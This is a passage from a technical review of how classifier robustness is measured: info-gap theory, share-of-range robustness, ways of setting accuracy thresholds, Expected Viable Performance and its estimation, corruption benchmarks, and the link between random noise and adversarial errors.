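Info-gap theory is a method for making decisions when nobody knows how far reality will depart from an estimate, or how likely each departure is. Its measure of robustness has the same form as the viable range. Ben-Haim (2018), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, defines it as the largest uncertainty at which the minimal requirements are still certain to hold:

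ĥ = max{ h : the requirements hold for every u in U(h) }

Here u is the unknown quantity, and U(h) is the set of values it could take if the estimate is off by at most h. The set contains only the estimate when h = 0, and it grows as h increases.

Ben-Haim's first example is a beam of length L that rests on a support at each end. The expected load is φ per metre, but the true load at any point may differ from it by up to h. In the worst case, the largest bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends the beam, is (φ + h)L²/8. The beam fails if this moment exceeds a critical value M, so its robustness is 8M/L² − φ. For a beam 4 metres long with an expected load of 1,000 newtons per metre and a critical moment of 3,000 newton-metres, the robustness is 500 newtons per metre. The load could be 50% heavier than expected along the whole beam without breaking it.

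For a classifier, u is a list of perturbations, one for each test input, and U(ε) contains every list in which no perturbation is larger than ε. The requirement is an accuracy of at least τ. The most harmful list in U(ε) reduces accuracy to a(ε), so D_τ is the largest uncertainty ε at which the classifier still meets the requirement.

Ben-Haim points out that a stricter requirement always leaves less robustness, and that the slope of this trade-off measures how much performance must be given up to gain robustness. For each percentage point by which the user lowers the required accuracy, S gains only about 0.005 of viable range, whereas R gains 0.025. Robustness is zero when the requirement equals the estimated performance. This would be the case for S in the mail-sorting business, where its clean accuracy of 95% just meets the requirement, so even the smallest perturbations can make it unusable.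 R, with 80%, isn't good enough even for unaltered addresses.

The robustness also depends on which departures from the estimate are in the set U(h). Ben-Haim repeats the calculation for a load and an uncertainty that are greatest in the middle of the beam and fall to zero at its ends. The 8 in the formula becomes π², and with the same numbers the robustness rises from 500 to about 851. The beam is no stronger, but h now describes a different set of loads. Viable ranges under L2 and L∞ are not comparable for the same reason.

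### The share of plausible alterations that a classifier tolerates

In 2020, Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, in *Dealing with Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, applied a minimum accuracy to accidental changes, such as blur from a microscope that has moved out of focus. They argued that adversarial examples may be unlikely in some fields and may not include the alterations that really happen there. For each type of alteration, the user chooses a range of plausible levels, from L to U, and a minimum accepted accuracy, Θ. Robustness is the share of that range in which accuracy is at least Θ:

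robustness = (1 / (U − L)) · ∫ 1[acc(i) ≥ Θ] di, for i from L to U

where acc(i) is the accuracy when every test image has an alteration of level i. In practice, the evaluator tests equally spaced levels and counts those that meet the minimum.

Because acc(i) is measured without searching for the worst perturbation of each image, it can fall and then recover as the level rises, unlike a(ε). A classifier that meets the minimum at ten of eleven levels and fails only at the fourth has a robustness of 91%, but a viable range would end at that failure.

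Arcaini and colleagues tested a small neural network for detecting invasive ductal carcinoma, a common breast cancer, in microscope images of tissue. Its accuracy was 86.46% on 66,931 unaltered test images, and they set Θ at 80%. The network tolerated every tested level of translation, rotation and zoom but did worse on the other four types of alteration. Each percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of levels out of 41.

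| Alteration | Chosen range | Levels with at least 80% accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −50% to +50% | 7 | 17.07% |
| Gaussian noise | variance 0 to 200 | 8 | 19.51% |
| Blur | radius 0 to 2 | 26 | 63.41% |
| JPEG compression | 0 to 100 | 36 | 87.80% |

These figures depend heavily on the chosen ranges. Suppose the seven acceptable brightness levels are those closest to normal, from −7.5% to +7.5%. With a range of −25% to +25% and the same spacing, the network would pass at 7 of 21 levels and score 33%. With a range of −10% to +10%, it would pass at 7 of 9 and score 78%. McCoppin and colleagues criticised the measure because scores are comparable only if every evaluator uses the same maximum. D_τ needs no maximum, but dividing by a range puts brightness and blur on a common scale, so the user can average them. The network's average is 73.47% over all eight types of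 alteration and 47% over the four that caused any failures.

Results also vary between studies of the same network. A year later, Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues retested it in *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, using 1,024 levels per alteration and the same minimum accuracy. Robustness to brightness rose by about 40 points to 57.27%, although the stated range was still −50% to +50%. The scores for noise, blur and compression, whose scales had changed, rose to 43.80%, 73.66% and 100%. The paper doesn't explain the differences. Finer sampling alone is unlikely to account for the rise in the brightness score, so the alterations or the test images probably differed in some other way.

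Testing 1,024 brightness levels took 693 minutes. Only the points where accuracy crosses the minimum affect the score, so Arcaini and colleagues developed a method that adds test levels only where a crossing seems possible. It tested 49 levels in 33 minutes, and its result was within 0.04 percentage points of the full test. Spacing the levels further apart is riskier, because accuracy can drop below the minimum and recover between two tested levels. Finding D_τ for a worst-case curve is easier because the curve never rises. An evaluator can repeatedly halve the interval that contains the crossing, and ten halvings narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

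A classifier can tolerate accidental alterations and still be vulnerable to attack. When Arcaini and colleagues retrained the breast-cancer network on altered images, its average robustness rose from 73.47% to 94.81%, but its vulnerability to an attack also rose, from 0.38 to 0.64. The vulnerability score is higher when the attack succeeds on more images or with less visible changes. Another version, retrained only on the four harmful types of alteration, had an average robustness of 97.29% and a vulnerability of 0.39.

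The group later built the measure into a software tool, which Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues (2021) describe in *ROBY*. The tool also accepts sounds and text, and users can add their own alterations.

### Where the threshold comes from

The most direct way to set a threshold is to compare the cost of errors with the savings from automation. Suppose the mail-sorting classifier saves s on every letter and each error costs c. At accuracy a, the average gain per letter is s − (1 − a)c, so the classifier breaks even at a threshold of a = 1 − s/c. A threshold of 95% therefore implies that an error costs twenty times as much as the classifier saves on a letter. If an error cost only ten times as much, the threshold would be 90%.

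When costs are hard to state, experts can judge what is safe. Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues worked with a company whose medical sensor uses a neural network to estimate the pressure of oxygen in blood (*Robustness assessment and improvement of a neural network for blood oxygen pressure estimation*). The network outputs a number, so the requirement was a maximum average error instead of a minimum accuracy. The company set the maximum at 10%, which physicians considered safe.

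McCoppin and colleagues also suggest a default for cases where the evaluator has no particular use in mind. It is based on Cohen's d, a statistic that expresses a difference as a multiple of the standard deviation. With C classes, random guessing is right with probability 1/C, and the standard deviation of a single guess, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, is √((1/C)(1 − 1/C)). The threshold is d standard deviations above chance:

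τ = 1/C + d · √( (1/C)(1 − 1/C) )

With d = 0.5, the formula gives the following thresholds.

| Number of classes | Default τ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% |

For 1,000 classes, a classifier passes the default threshold even if it is wrong 98% of the time. It clearly does better than guessing, but that doesn't make it useful. In their main examples, McCoppin and colleagues instead used thresholds of 50% for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 70% for CIFAR-10. They wrote that the choice should depend on the costs and benefits of the particular application, and left methods for setting the threshold to future work.

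The formula can also be too lenient when some classes are more common than others. About 72% of the images in the breast-cancer dataset show benign tissue. A classifier that labels every image benign would therefore be about 72% accurate, close to the default threshold of 75% for two classes, but would miss every cancer. Arcaini and colleagues required 80%, which is only about eight points above that classifier's accuracy. For such a task, a minimum share of cancers detected may be more useful than a minimum accuracy. Both groups allow other performance measures in place of accuracy.

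Regulation could also supply a threshold, but the European Union's AI Act doesn't give a number. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices or hiring, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate their systems are and which metrics they used. According to the copy of *Article 15* on the AI Act Documents website, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other.

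Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) found in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act is ambiguous about how robust a system must be. One paragraph requires an appropriate level of robustness, and another requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. They conclude that the second phrase specifies what "appropriate" means in the first. Deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, fall under cybersecurity, where the law requires only resilience and technical solutions that suit the circumstances and risks. In both cases the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the provider chooses the accuracy metric.

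A requirement based on the state of the art differs from a viability threshold because it compares a system with other systems instead of with its users' needs. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench has a worst-case accuracy of 73.71%, which is state of the art for its perturbation budget but too low for a user who needs 95%.

Technical standards are supposed to make the Act's requirements more specific. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for specifications on both accuracy and robustness. The major published standards that the Luxembourg site Portail Qualité listed in 2026 include none on either subject. The planned accuracy standard, part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a single minimum for all uses.

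The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a separate series on neural networks. A draft of its second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), lets evaluators either check whether the variation in a network's output stays under a threshold or find the largest stable domain, which resembles what D_τ measures. The draft's definition gives no value for the threshold, and the abstract of the final version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), describes a methodology for using mathematical proofs without mentioning a required level. So for now, providers and their customers mostly have to choose τ themselves.

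### The cliff at the threshold

A strict threshold can put two nearly identical classifiers in opposite categories. Suppose one is 70.5% accurate at every perturbation size tested and the other is 69.5% accurate. With τ = 0.70, the first is viable over the whole range and the second is never viable, although the first correctly classifies only ten more images per thousand.

A test on 1,000 images can't reliably show which side of the threshold these classifiers are on. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 0.0145, nearly three times each classifier's distance from the threshold. More than a third of such tests would put a given classifier on the wrong side. With about 34,000 images, the distance of 0.005 would equal two standard errors.

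If accuracy falls steadily instead of staying flat, the same error has a smaller effect. It moves the end of the viable range, D_τ, by the error in accuracy divided by the slope of the curve. For S, an error of 0.0145 moves D_τ by 0.0145 / 1.9, or about 0.008. For R, the same error moves D_τ by 0.0145 / 0.4, or about 0.036, which is 14% of R's viable range. A test of a given size therefore locates the end of the range less precisely when a classifier's accuracy declines more slowly.

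One remedy is to require a margin above the 70% threshold. With 1,000 test images, an evaluator needs a measured accuracy of about 72.4% to be about 95% confident that the true accuracy is at least 70%. This requirement reduces S's viable range from 0.13 to 0.12 and R's from 0.25 to 0.19. The margin guards against chance in the choice of test images, but a small difference in accuracy around 72.4% still decides whether a classifier counts as viable.

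Another remedy is to make the score change gradually instead of jumping between 0 and 1 at the threshold. In the blood-oxygen study, Arcaini and colleagues compared two ways of scoring an average error e against the maximum Θ. The strict version gives 1 if e is at most Θ and 0 otherwise. The graded version gives max(Θ − e, 0) / Θ, so with a maximum of 10%, an error of 2% scores 0.8 and an error of 9% scores 0.1. The corresponding score for a classifier would be max(a − τ, 0) / (1 − τ). The two nearly identical classifiers would then score 0.017 and 0, instead of 1 and 0. Woods and colleagues' area measures the same thing, except that it uses the accuracy of a naive classifier in place of τ and omits the division by 1 − τ. McCoppin and colleagues mention "soft" thresholds as future work.

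The choice between strict and graded scoring changes both the network's scores and the order of the alterations. Averaged over all levels of six alterations to the sensor's signal, the network scored 69.85% with strict scoring and 31.06% with graded scoring. It scored higher for random noise (86.27%) than for a cut-off signal peak (82.96%) with strict scoring, but lower for noise (32.89%) than for the cut-off peak (48.84%) with graded scoring. The network's error stayed within the limit over more of the range for noise, but by a smaller margin, since the ratios of graded to strict scores imply that the average error at the levels that passed was about 6% with noise and 4% with a cut-off peak.

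The company chose strict scoring because the physicians considered any error rate below 10% safe and didn't care about the difference between 4% and 6%. The mail-sorting business still loses money on each error when its error rate is below the 5% limit, so a strict pass or fail would hide differences it cares about.

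## Expected viable performance

Expected Viable Performance (EVP) takes into account both the width of the viable range and the accuracy within it. It is a special case of a general formula for robustness from cognitive science.

Walsh, Einstein and Gluck (2013), in *A Quantification of Robustness*, objected that researchers in many fields talked about robustness vaguely and seldom analysed it formally. They proposed a way to calculate it and tried it on heuristics, the rules of thumb that psychologists often describe as robust. As McCoppin and colleagues restate the method, the robustness of a system s is its expected functionality:

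robustness(s) = ∫ f(s, ε) · p(ε) dε

f(s, ε) is how well the system performs under a perturbation of size ε, and p(ε) is the probability density of that size. The integral is a weighted average, so common perturbations count more than rare ones.

Suppose a car engine delivers all of its normal power on mild days, 80% on hot days and 40% on freezing days. If 70% of days are mild, 20% hot and 10% freezing, its expected functionality is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.90. In a colder place, where 40% of days are mild, 10% hot and 50% freezing, the same engine scores 0.68. The score therefore depends on the climate as well as the engine. Gluck and colleagues made the same point earlier about the foraging strategies they studied, whose ranking depends on which environments the animal meets and how often.

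Biologists use a similar integral. *Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems* (Česka, Šafránek and colleagues, 2014) takes its version from the systems biologist Kitano, who defined robustness as a system's average function over all perturbations, weighted by their probabilities. Kitano counts function as zero if a perturbation pushes the system below a set minimum, and otherwise as a share of its normal level, so a cell whose energy production falls by 20% scores 0.8. EVP also has a minimum, but it uses accuracy itself instead of a share of clean accuracy. With shares, R would start at 1 despite getting 20% of unaltered inputs wrong.

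### From expected functionality to EVP

McCoppin and colleagues begin by defining the functionality of a classifier. It equals accuracy where accuracy is at least τ, and zero where it is lower:

f(ε) = a(ε) if a(ε) ≥ τ, and 0 if a(ε) < τ

Putting this into the integral gives

∫ a(ε) · 1[a(ε) ≥ τ] · p(ε) dε

The formula still needs a distribution p. If the evaluator knows nothing about which sizes will occur, McCoppin and colleagues recommend giving equal weight to every size from 0 to some maximum M. The maximum has to be large enough that none of the classifiers in the comparison is viable beyond it. The density is then 1/M, and expected functionality becomes

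(1/M) · ∫₀^M a(ε) · 1[a(ε) ≥ τ] dε

The factor 1/M is the same for every classifier, so it can't affect their order, and McCoppin and colleagues drop it. They also end the integral at D_τ, because functionality is zero at larger sizes. What remains is the area under the accuracy-perturbation curve over the viable range:

EVP(τ) = ∫₀^{D_τ} a(ε) dε

Because EVP omits the factor 1/M, a classifier's score stays the same when other classifiers are added to the comparison. At τ = 0.70, R's expected functionality is 0.75 if M is 0.25 and 0.19 if M is 1, but its EVP is 0.188 in both cases. Without 1/M, however, EVP is no longer an average accuracy between 0 and 1.

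For adversarial perturbations, the expectation is taken only over perturbation size, and a(ε) is still the worst-case accuracy at each size. It is as if chance set the attacker's budget, and the attacker then found the most harmful perturbation within that budget for every input. In the earlier example of three pictures, worst-case accuracy was 67% at a budget of 0.1 and 33% at 0.2. If the two budgets are equally likely and τ is 0.5, the classifier's functionality is 67% at 0.1 and zero at 0.2, so its expected functionality is 33%. Picture B adds nothing to this score, even though the classifier gets it right under nine of the ten perturbations of size 0.1.

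Weighting all perturbation sizes equally is also very different from weighting all perturbations equally. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions almost all perturbations within an L2 budget are close to the maximum size. Fewer than one in ten trillion are smaller than 99% of the budget (0.99^3,072 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴). A uniform draw from these perturbations would almost never produce a small one, whereas EVP gives half of its weight to the lower half of the size range.

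### How S and R score

When accuracy falls in a straight line from a clean accuracy A, the average accuracy over the viable range is halfway between A and τ, so

EVP(τ) = D_τ · (A + τ) / 2

At τ = 0.70, S has a viable range of 0.1316 and an average accuracy of 0.825 within it, which gives an EVP of 0.109. R's range is 0.25 and its average accuracy is 0.75, so its EVP is 0.188. The table gives the results for other thresholds.

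| Threshold τ | EVP of S | EVP of R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.172 | 0.488 |
| 0.70 | 0.109 | 0.188 |
| 0.755 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 0.78 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| 0.85 | 0.047 | 0 |

R has the higher EVP at thresholds below about 0.755, and S has the higher EVP above that. S's viable range becomes wider than R's at nearly the same threshold, 0.76. Between 0.755 and 0.76, R's range is still slightly wider, but S is accurate enough within its own range to have the higher EVP.

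The two measures agree so closely because accuracy within the viable range must be between τ and 1. A classifier with a wider viable range can therefore have a lower EVP only if its range is less than 1/τ times as wide as the other's, which means less than about 43% wider at τ = 0.70 and about 5% wider at τ = 0.95. EVP therefore adds little information beyond the viable range for users with strict requirements, but it can add more if the threshold is low or the ranges are equal. For example, the earlier pair of classifiers both fail at 0.25, but their accuracies before that point are 71% and 99%, so their EVPs are 0.178 and 0.248.

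### An average of capped distances

The full area under the curve is the mean of the minimum adversarial distances r(x). Ending the area at D_τ means that no single input can contribute more than D_τ, so

EVP(τ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min( r(xᵢ), D_τ )

The five earlier pictures have distances of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.1, with a mean of 0.5. With τ = 0.5, the viable range ends at 0.1, where accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. Capping the distances at 0.1 gives 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and their mean is an EVP of 0.08. The one unusually stable picture accounts for 84% of the full area but only a quarter of the EVP, and making it even more stable would not change the EVP.

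However, the cap depends on the classifier, which gives some inputs a lot of influence over EVP. Suppose a developer raises one of the 0.1 distances to 0.2. Accuracy is now 60% between 0.1 and 0.2, so the viable range extends to 0.2 and EVP rises from 0.08 to 0.14. Only a third of the increase comes from the picture that improved. The rest comes from two pictures whose distances haven't changed but which now count up to 0.2. On a large test set, one picture would have much less effect, but a developer who wanted a higher EVP would still do best by working on the inputs that fail near D_τ.

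An evaluator who already has minimum distances from an attack can therefore calculate EVP by averaging the capped values. An attack that finds perturbations 1.5 times as large as necessary would raise S's measured EVP at τ = 0.70 from 0.109 to 0.163.

### Which sizes count

The maximum perturbation size M can be left out of the formula only if it is large enough. Suppose M is 0.1, so that an evaluator gives equal weight to sizes from 0 to 0.1 and none to larger ones. Both classifiers are above 70% throughout this range. S scores higher, with an average accuracy of 85.5% against 78% for R, although R has the higher EVP at the same threshold. S stays ahead until M reaches about 0.14. Raising M beyond 0.25, where R's viable range ends, shrinks both scores in the same proportion.

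EVP therefore treats perturbations of every size up to the end of the widest viable range as equally likely. Someone who knows more about the perturbations can use a better distribution in the general integral. For example, if 80% of a company's inputs are unaltered and the rest have perturbation sizes spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, expected functionality at τ = 0.70 is 0.847 for S and 0.790 for R. R is better only if fewer than about 68% of inputs are unaltered. EVP gives unaltered inputs no special weight, so R scores higher on it whatever their share.

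Equal weighting also depends on how perturbation size is measured. Engineers often describe noise by its energy, which is proportional to the square of the L2 norm. If every energy up to a maximum is equally likely, the upper half of the L2 range gets three quarters of the weight rather than half. This can change the order of two nearly tied classifiers. At τ = 0.757, S has a slightly higher EVP than R when the weight is spread evenly over L2 norms, but R has the higher EVP when it is spread evenly over squared norms.

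### Estimating the area from a few sizes

Evaluators who don't have minimum distances have to measure accuracy at a series of sizes, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, with ε₀ = 0 for unaltered inputs. McCoppin and colleagues then estimate EVP with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas beneath them:

EVP(τ) ≈ Σᵢ ½ · ( f(εᵢ) + f(εᵢ₋₁) ) · (εᵢ − εᵢ₋₁)

The rule works well where functionality changes gradually but badly at D_τ, where functionality drops from τ to zero at once. Suppose an evaluator measures R in steps of 0.25 with τ = 0.70. R's functionality is 0.80 at size 0, 0.70 at 0.25 and zero at 0.5. The area over the first step is 0.1875, which is the correct answer. But the rule also adds the 0.0875 under a straight line from 0.70 to zero across the second step, so the total is 0.275, which is 47% too high.

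The estimate can also be too low. If the threshold is 70.1% instead of 70%, R narrowly fails at 0.25, and the estimate falls from 0.275 to 0.100, while the true EVP falls only from 0.188 to 0.186. The error at the drop can reach about half the step size times the accuracy there. At τ = 0.70, this is 0.0875 for steps of 0.25, 0.035 for steps of 0.1 and 0.0035 for steps of 0.01.

McCoppin and colleagues recommend increasing the perturbation size in steps of at most 0.1 in L2 distance, and in smaller steps wherever the curve has visible bumps. In their test on a CIFAR-10 network, the estimate stabilized once the steps were below 0.2. They also note that PGD's own step, which they set to 0.005, has to be smaller than the gap between the measured sizes. Smaller steps take more computation because each size needs a new attack on the whole test set. Covering sizes up to 1 takes ten attacks with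 steps of 0.1 and a hundred with steps of 0.01.

The evaluator can avoid most of the error without extra attacks by drawing a line between the last accuracy above the threshold τ and the first one below it, then ending the area where the line crosses τ. The accuracy curves of S and R are straight, so this method gives the exact EVP for both, even with steps of 0.25.

Another way to handle the error is to report bounds on it. Functionality never rises as the worst-case budget grows, so the true area lies between two sums, one using the higher value in each step and one using the lower. For R with steps of 0.25, the sums are 0.375 and 0.175. Česka and colleagues' method for cells also produces guaranteed upper and lower bounds, so it can't miss a sudden change between sampled points.

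### What the experiments found

McCoppin and colleagues tried EVP on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network. They took pretrained versions from a public software library, some with standard training and others with adversarial training at different budgets. The networks classified either CIFAR-10 images or the larger ImageNet images.

On CIFAR-10, with τ = 0.70, the network trained at an L2 budget of 0.5 had a higher EVP than those trained at larger budgets. Training against larger perturbations improves accuracy under large perturbations but lowers it under small ones. Here, most of the gains came where accuracy was already below 70%, so they didn't count toward EVP, while the losses came where it was above 70%. McCoppin and colleagues say the same exchange would have raised the Accuracy-Robustness Area, which counts all accuracy above that of a naive classifier.

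They then varied the threshold and recorded which of four CIFAR-10 networks had the highest EVP.

| Threshold | Network with the highest EVP |
|---|---|
| Above about 95% | Standard training |
| 85% to 95% | Adversarial training at an L2 budget of 0.25 |
| Below 85% | Adversarial training at larger budgets, which increase as the threshold falls |

The pattern is the same as for S and R. A classifier scores zero at any threshold above its clean accuracy, so only the standard network has a nonzero EVP at the strictest thresholds. This result helps developers choose a training method because it connects the training budget, which they often take from earlier papers, to a requirement that the user can state. A user who needs 90% accuracy would choose light adversarial training, and one who can accept 60% would choose heavier training.

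On ImageNet, McCoppin and colleagues compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one at τ = 0.50, under both L2 and L∞. The adversarially trained network's accuracy declined more slowly, and its EVP was higher.

Nearly all of these results appear as graphs, without the values. This makes the CIFAR-10 comparison at τ = 0.70 hard to judge. With the steps of 0.25 used there, the trapezoid rule can be wrong by almost 0.09 for each network, and readers can't check whether the differences were larger than that. The networks also all had the same design. PGD was the only attack, so the true EVPs may be lower.

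The only value they report is an EVP of 6.5 for the standard CIFAR-10 network, measured in steps of 0.01. This only makes sense if accuracy is in percentage points, so it corresponds to 0.065 on the scale used for S and R. If the threshold was again 70%, accuracy within the viable range was between 70% and 100%, so the range was between 0.065 and 0.093 wide. Steps of 0.25 would have skipped the whole range and, with a clean accuracy of about 95%, the trapezoid rule would have given roughly 0.12, nearly twice the finer estimate.

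### Comparison with the Accuracy-Robustness Area

The measure most similar to EVP is the Accuracy-Robustness Area of Woods and colleagues. If τ equals the accuracy N of a naive classifier, both measures cover the same perturbation sizes and differ only in that EVP includes the rectangle below N. With N = 0.1, S has an EVP of 0.235 and an Accuracy-Robustness Area of 0.190, and R has 0.788 and 0.613. The rectangle is wider for classifiers that tolerate larger perturbations, so R's score is 3.4 times S's on EVP, somewhat more than the 3.2 times on the Accuracy-Robustness Area.

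At the higher thresholds that users are likely to set, EVP and the area under the accuracy curve can rank networks in opposite orders. In Woods and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, their own network had a larger area than the adversarially trained network from Madry's group. But their network's clean accuracy was only 68.4%, so at τ = 0.70 its EVP is zero and only the Madry network would be usable. Woods and colleagues noted that both curves are close to straight lines, and if they are treated as straight, the EVP ranking reverses at a threshold of about 55%.

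The network from Madry's group was also a ResNet-50. Like the network that did best in McCoppin and colleagues' test at the 70% threshold, it was trained against L2 perturbations of about 0.5. The straight-line approximation gives it an EVP of about 0.35 in L2 distance at that threshold. This is about five times the 0.065 that McCoppin and colleagues found for standard training, although the two figures come from different attacks.

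EVP also counts accuracy all the way down to zero, even though a classifier below τ is useless. At τ = 0.70, 93% of R's EVP comes from the rectangle below the threshold. If we count only the area between the curve and the threshold, S scores 0.016 and R scores 0.0125, so the ranking reverses.

For McCoppin and colleagues' mail-sorting example, the area above the threshold is a better measure than EVP. By the earlier break-even calculation, the business gains c(a − τ) per letter compared with sorting by hand, where c is the cost of an error. At exactly 95% accuracy, it gains nothing, but that accuracy still counts as 0.95 in EVP. EVP suits a user who benefits from every correct answer and has no alternative if the system becomes too unreliable to use.

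EVP can also overrate classifiers that ignore their input. On the breast-cancer images, a program that always outputs "benign" stays about 72% accurate under any perturbation, so its EVP is infinite when the threshold τ is 70%. The Accuracy-Robustness Area avoids this problem if that program is used as the naive classifier. To avoid it with EVP, an evaluator has to set τ above the accuracy of the best constant answer.

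### Units and natural perturbations

An EVP is an accuracy multiplied by a perturbation size, so its value depends on the units of both. Expressing accuracy as a percentage instead of a fraction multiplies the EVP by 100, and measuring colour values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies it by 255. EVPs under L2 cannot be compared with EVPs under L∞, and the same is true of viable ranges.

The L2 norm also grows with the size of the picture. Changing every value by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 3.9 for a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture. A network that tolerates the same change per pixel on both datasets would therefore have an EVP about seven times as high on ImageNet. An evaluator could remove this effect by calculating EVP on Woods and colleagues' scale, which adjusts the L2 norm for the number of values.

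McCoppin and colleagues also intend EVP for natural perturbations, such as noise or changes in lighting, and for performance measures other than accuracy. The derivation needs more care in these cases because it ends the area at D_τ, which assumes that a classifier stays below the threshold once it falls below it. This is always true of worst-case accuracy, but not always of accuracy under natural perturbations.

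Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate at every noise level from 0 to 1, except between 0.3 and 0.4, where its accuracy is 65%. With τ = 0.70, the integral over all viable levels is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the integral up to D_τ is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. McCoppin and colleagues' final definition gives the lower figure, but their trapezoid formula adds up functionality over all the measured perturbation sizes and gives roughly the higher one. An evaluator has to choose one and say which. The higher figure is the expected functionality if all noise levels are equally likely. The lower one is more suitable if the noise grows gradually while the system is running and users would switch it off at the first failure.

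Some natural changes can also go in either direction from normal. The car engine runs badly in both cold and hot weather, so temperature does not fit a single scale that starts at zero perturbation and only increases. The evaluator can calculate one EVP for falling temperatures and another for rising ones, or use the lower performance at each distance from normal. If weather records show how often each temperature occurs, the evaluator can use those frequencies directly in the general integral and needs neither equal weights nor D_τ.

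### Later work

McCoppin and colleagues presented EVP in 2023 at ICMLA, a machine learning conference. No later paper appears to have used it, so readers have no independent EVP results and no agreed thresholds for comparing new classifiers with old ones.

Researchers in other areas have continued to use similar measures without adopting EVP. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), on robots that handle small parts, tests each control program at four levels of perturbation, from none to severe. It reports the area under the success curve divided by the maximum level, with no minimum success rate. Suppose one program succeeds 90%, 80%, 45% and 0% of the time at levels 0 to 3, and another succeeds 90%, 50%, 50% and 50% of the time. Both score 56.7%. If the user needs a success rate of at least 70%, the first program is viable up to a level of about 1.3 and the second only up to 0.5. Their EVPs, also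 divided by the maximum level, are 35% and 13%.

*Table2Image* (2024), which presents a method for classifying data in tables, reports area and tolerance separately. Area is the average performance over a range of severities, and tolerance is the severity needed to reduce performance by a set amount τ. Because τ is measured from the classifier's own starting performance, a classifier can have a high tolerance without ever being accurate enough to use. For any τ, R tolerates at least four times as much perturbation as S, but a user who needs 85% accuracy can't use R at all.

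## Average accuracy under random perturbations

In EVP, chance decides only how large a perturbation may be, and an attacker still picks the worst one within that size for every input. When fog or sensor noise alters a picture, nobody picks the perturbation. Average accuracy under random perturbation is the probability of a correct answer when the perturbation itself comes from a stated distribution P:

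average accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ Pr{ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ }, with δ drawn from P

Average accuracy under random perturbations replaces the minimum over perturbations in the worst-case accuracy formula with a probability. To estimate it, an evaluator draws random perturbations for each input and counts the correct answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this measure probabilistic robustness in *PRBench*, their benchmark for it.

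### Blur, fog and other common corruptions

The most familiar tests of this kind use common corruptions such as blur, fog, noise and JPEG compression. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, applies 15 of them to ImageNet images at five levels of severity. These tests usually average the accuracy, whereas Arcaini and colleagues counted the levels at which accuracy met a required minimum.

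*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It applies 49 types of alteration, most of them at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. On the multiple-choice questions in MMBench, mild glass blur, which makes a picture look as if it is behind frosted glass, lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 8.1 percentage points. A severe loss of brightness lowered it by only 1.6 points.

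The average hides some large failures. Molmo2-8B, one of the models, answers 88.4% of the questions correctly with unaltered pictures. According to Saxena and colleagues' figures, it loses only about 2 points on average over the 133 settings, but 33.9 points in the worst setting. Across the models, the largest drops came from resizing and warping the pictures. Software that prepares pictures for a model may resize all of them, so its users would get the low accuracy every time.

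Average accuracy under corruption depends on which corruptions the test includes and how much weight each gets. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists an average accuracy of 25.7% on ImageNet-C for a version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web. In the same table, the average is 13.7% over the three kinds of noise and 33.4% over snow, frost and fog.

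The model may also have seen the corruptions in training. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found blur, noise and compression much like ImageNet-C's in the web datasets used to train current models. They built a new test from six artificial distortions, such as replacing each small tile of a picture with another picture of similar colour. The accuracies of nine web-trained models had a standard deviation of about 27 points on this test, compared with about 10 on older ones. Having trained on blur is not a problem if the user's camera produces the same blur, but a high score on familiar corruptions is weak evidence of how well a model will handle unfamiliar ones.

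### Why random noise misses nearby errors

A classifier can be right under almost every random perturbation and still have an error very close to every input. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) uses the simplest case, a flat decision boundary, to relate robustness to random perturbations and robustness to worst-case ones.

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in a picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it. That part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many values the picture has. If the boundary is at an L2 distance r, the error rate μ under noise is 1 − Φ(r/σ), so

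r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.233 from the input. The typical L2 norm of the noise is σ√d, where d is the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 picture this is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is about 24 times the distance to the boundary. Noise this long rarely crosses the boundary because its length is spread over 3,072 directions, whereas an attacker puts the whole perturbation into the one harmful direction. With only three values, the typical noise vector would have a length of 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary.

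Making errors rarer moves a flat boundary away only slowly. The table uses the same noise, with σ = 0.1.

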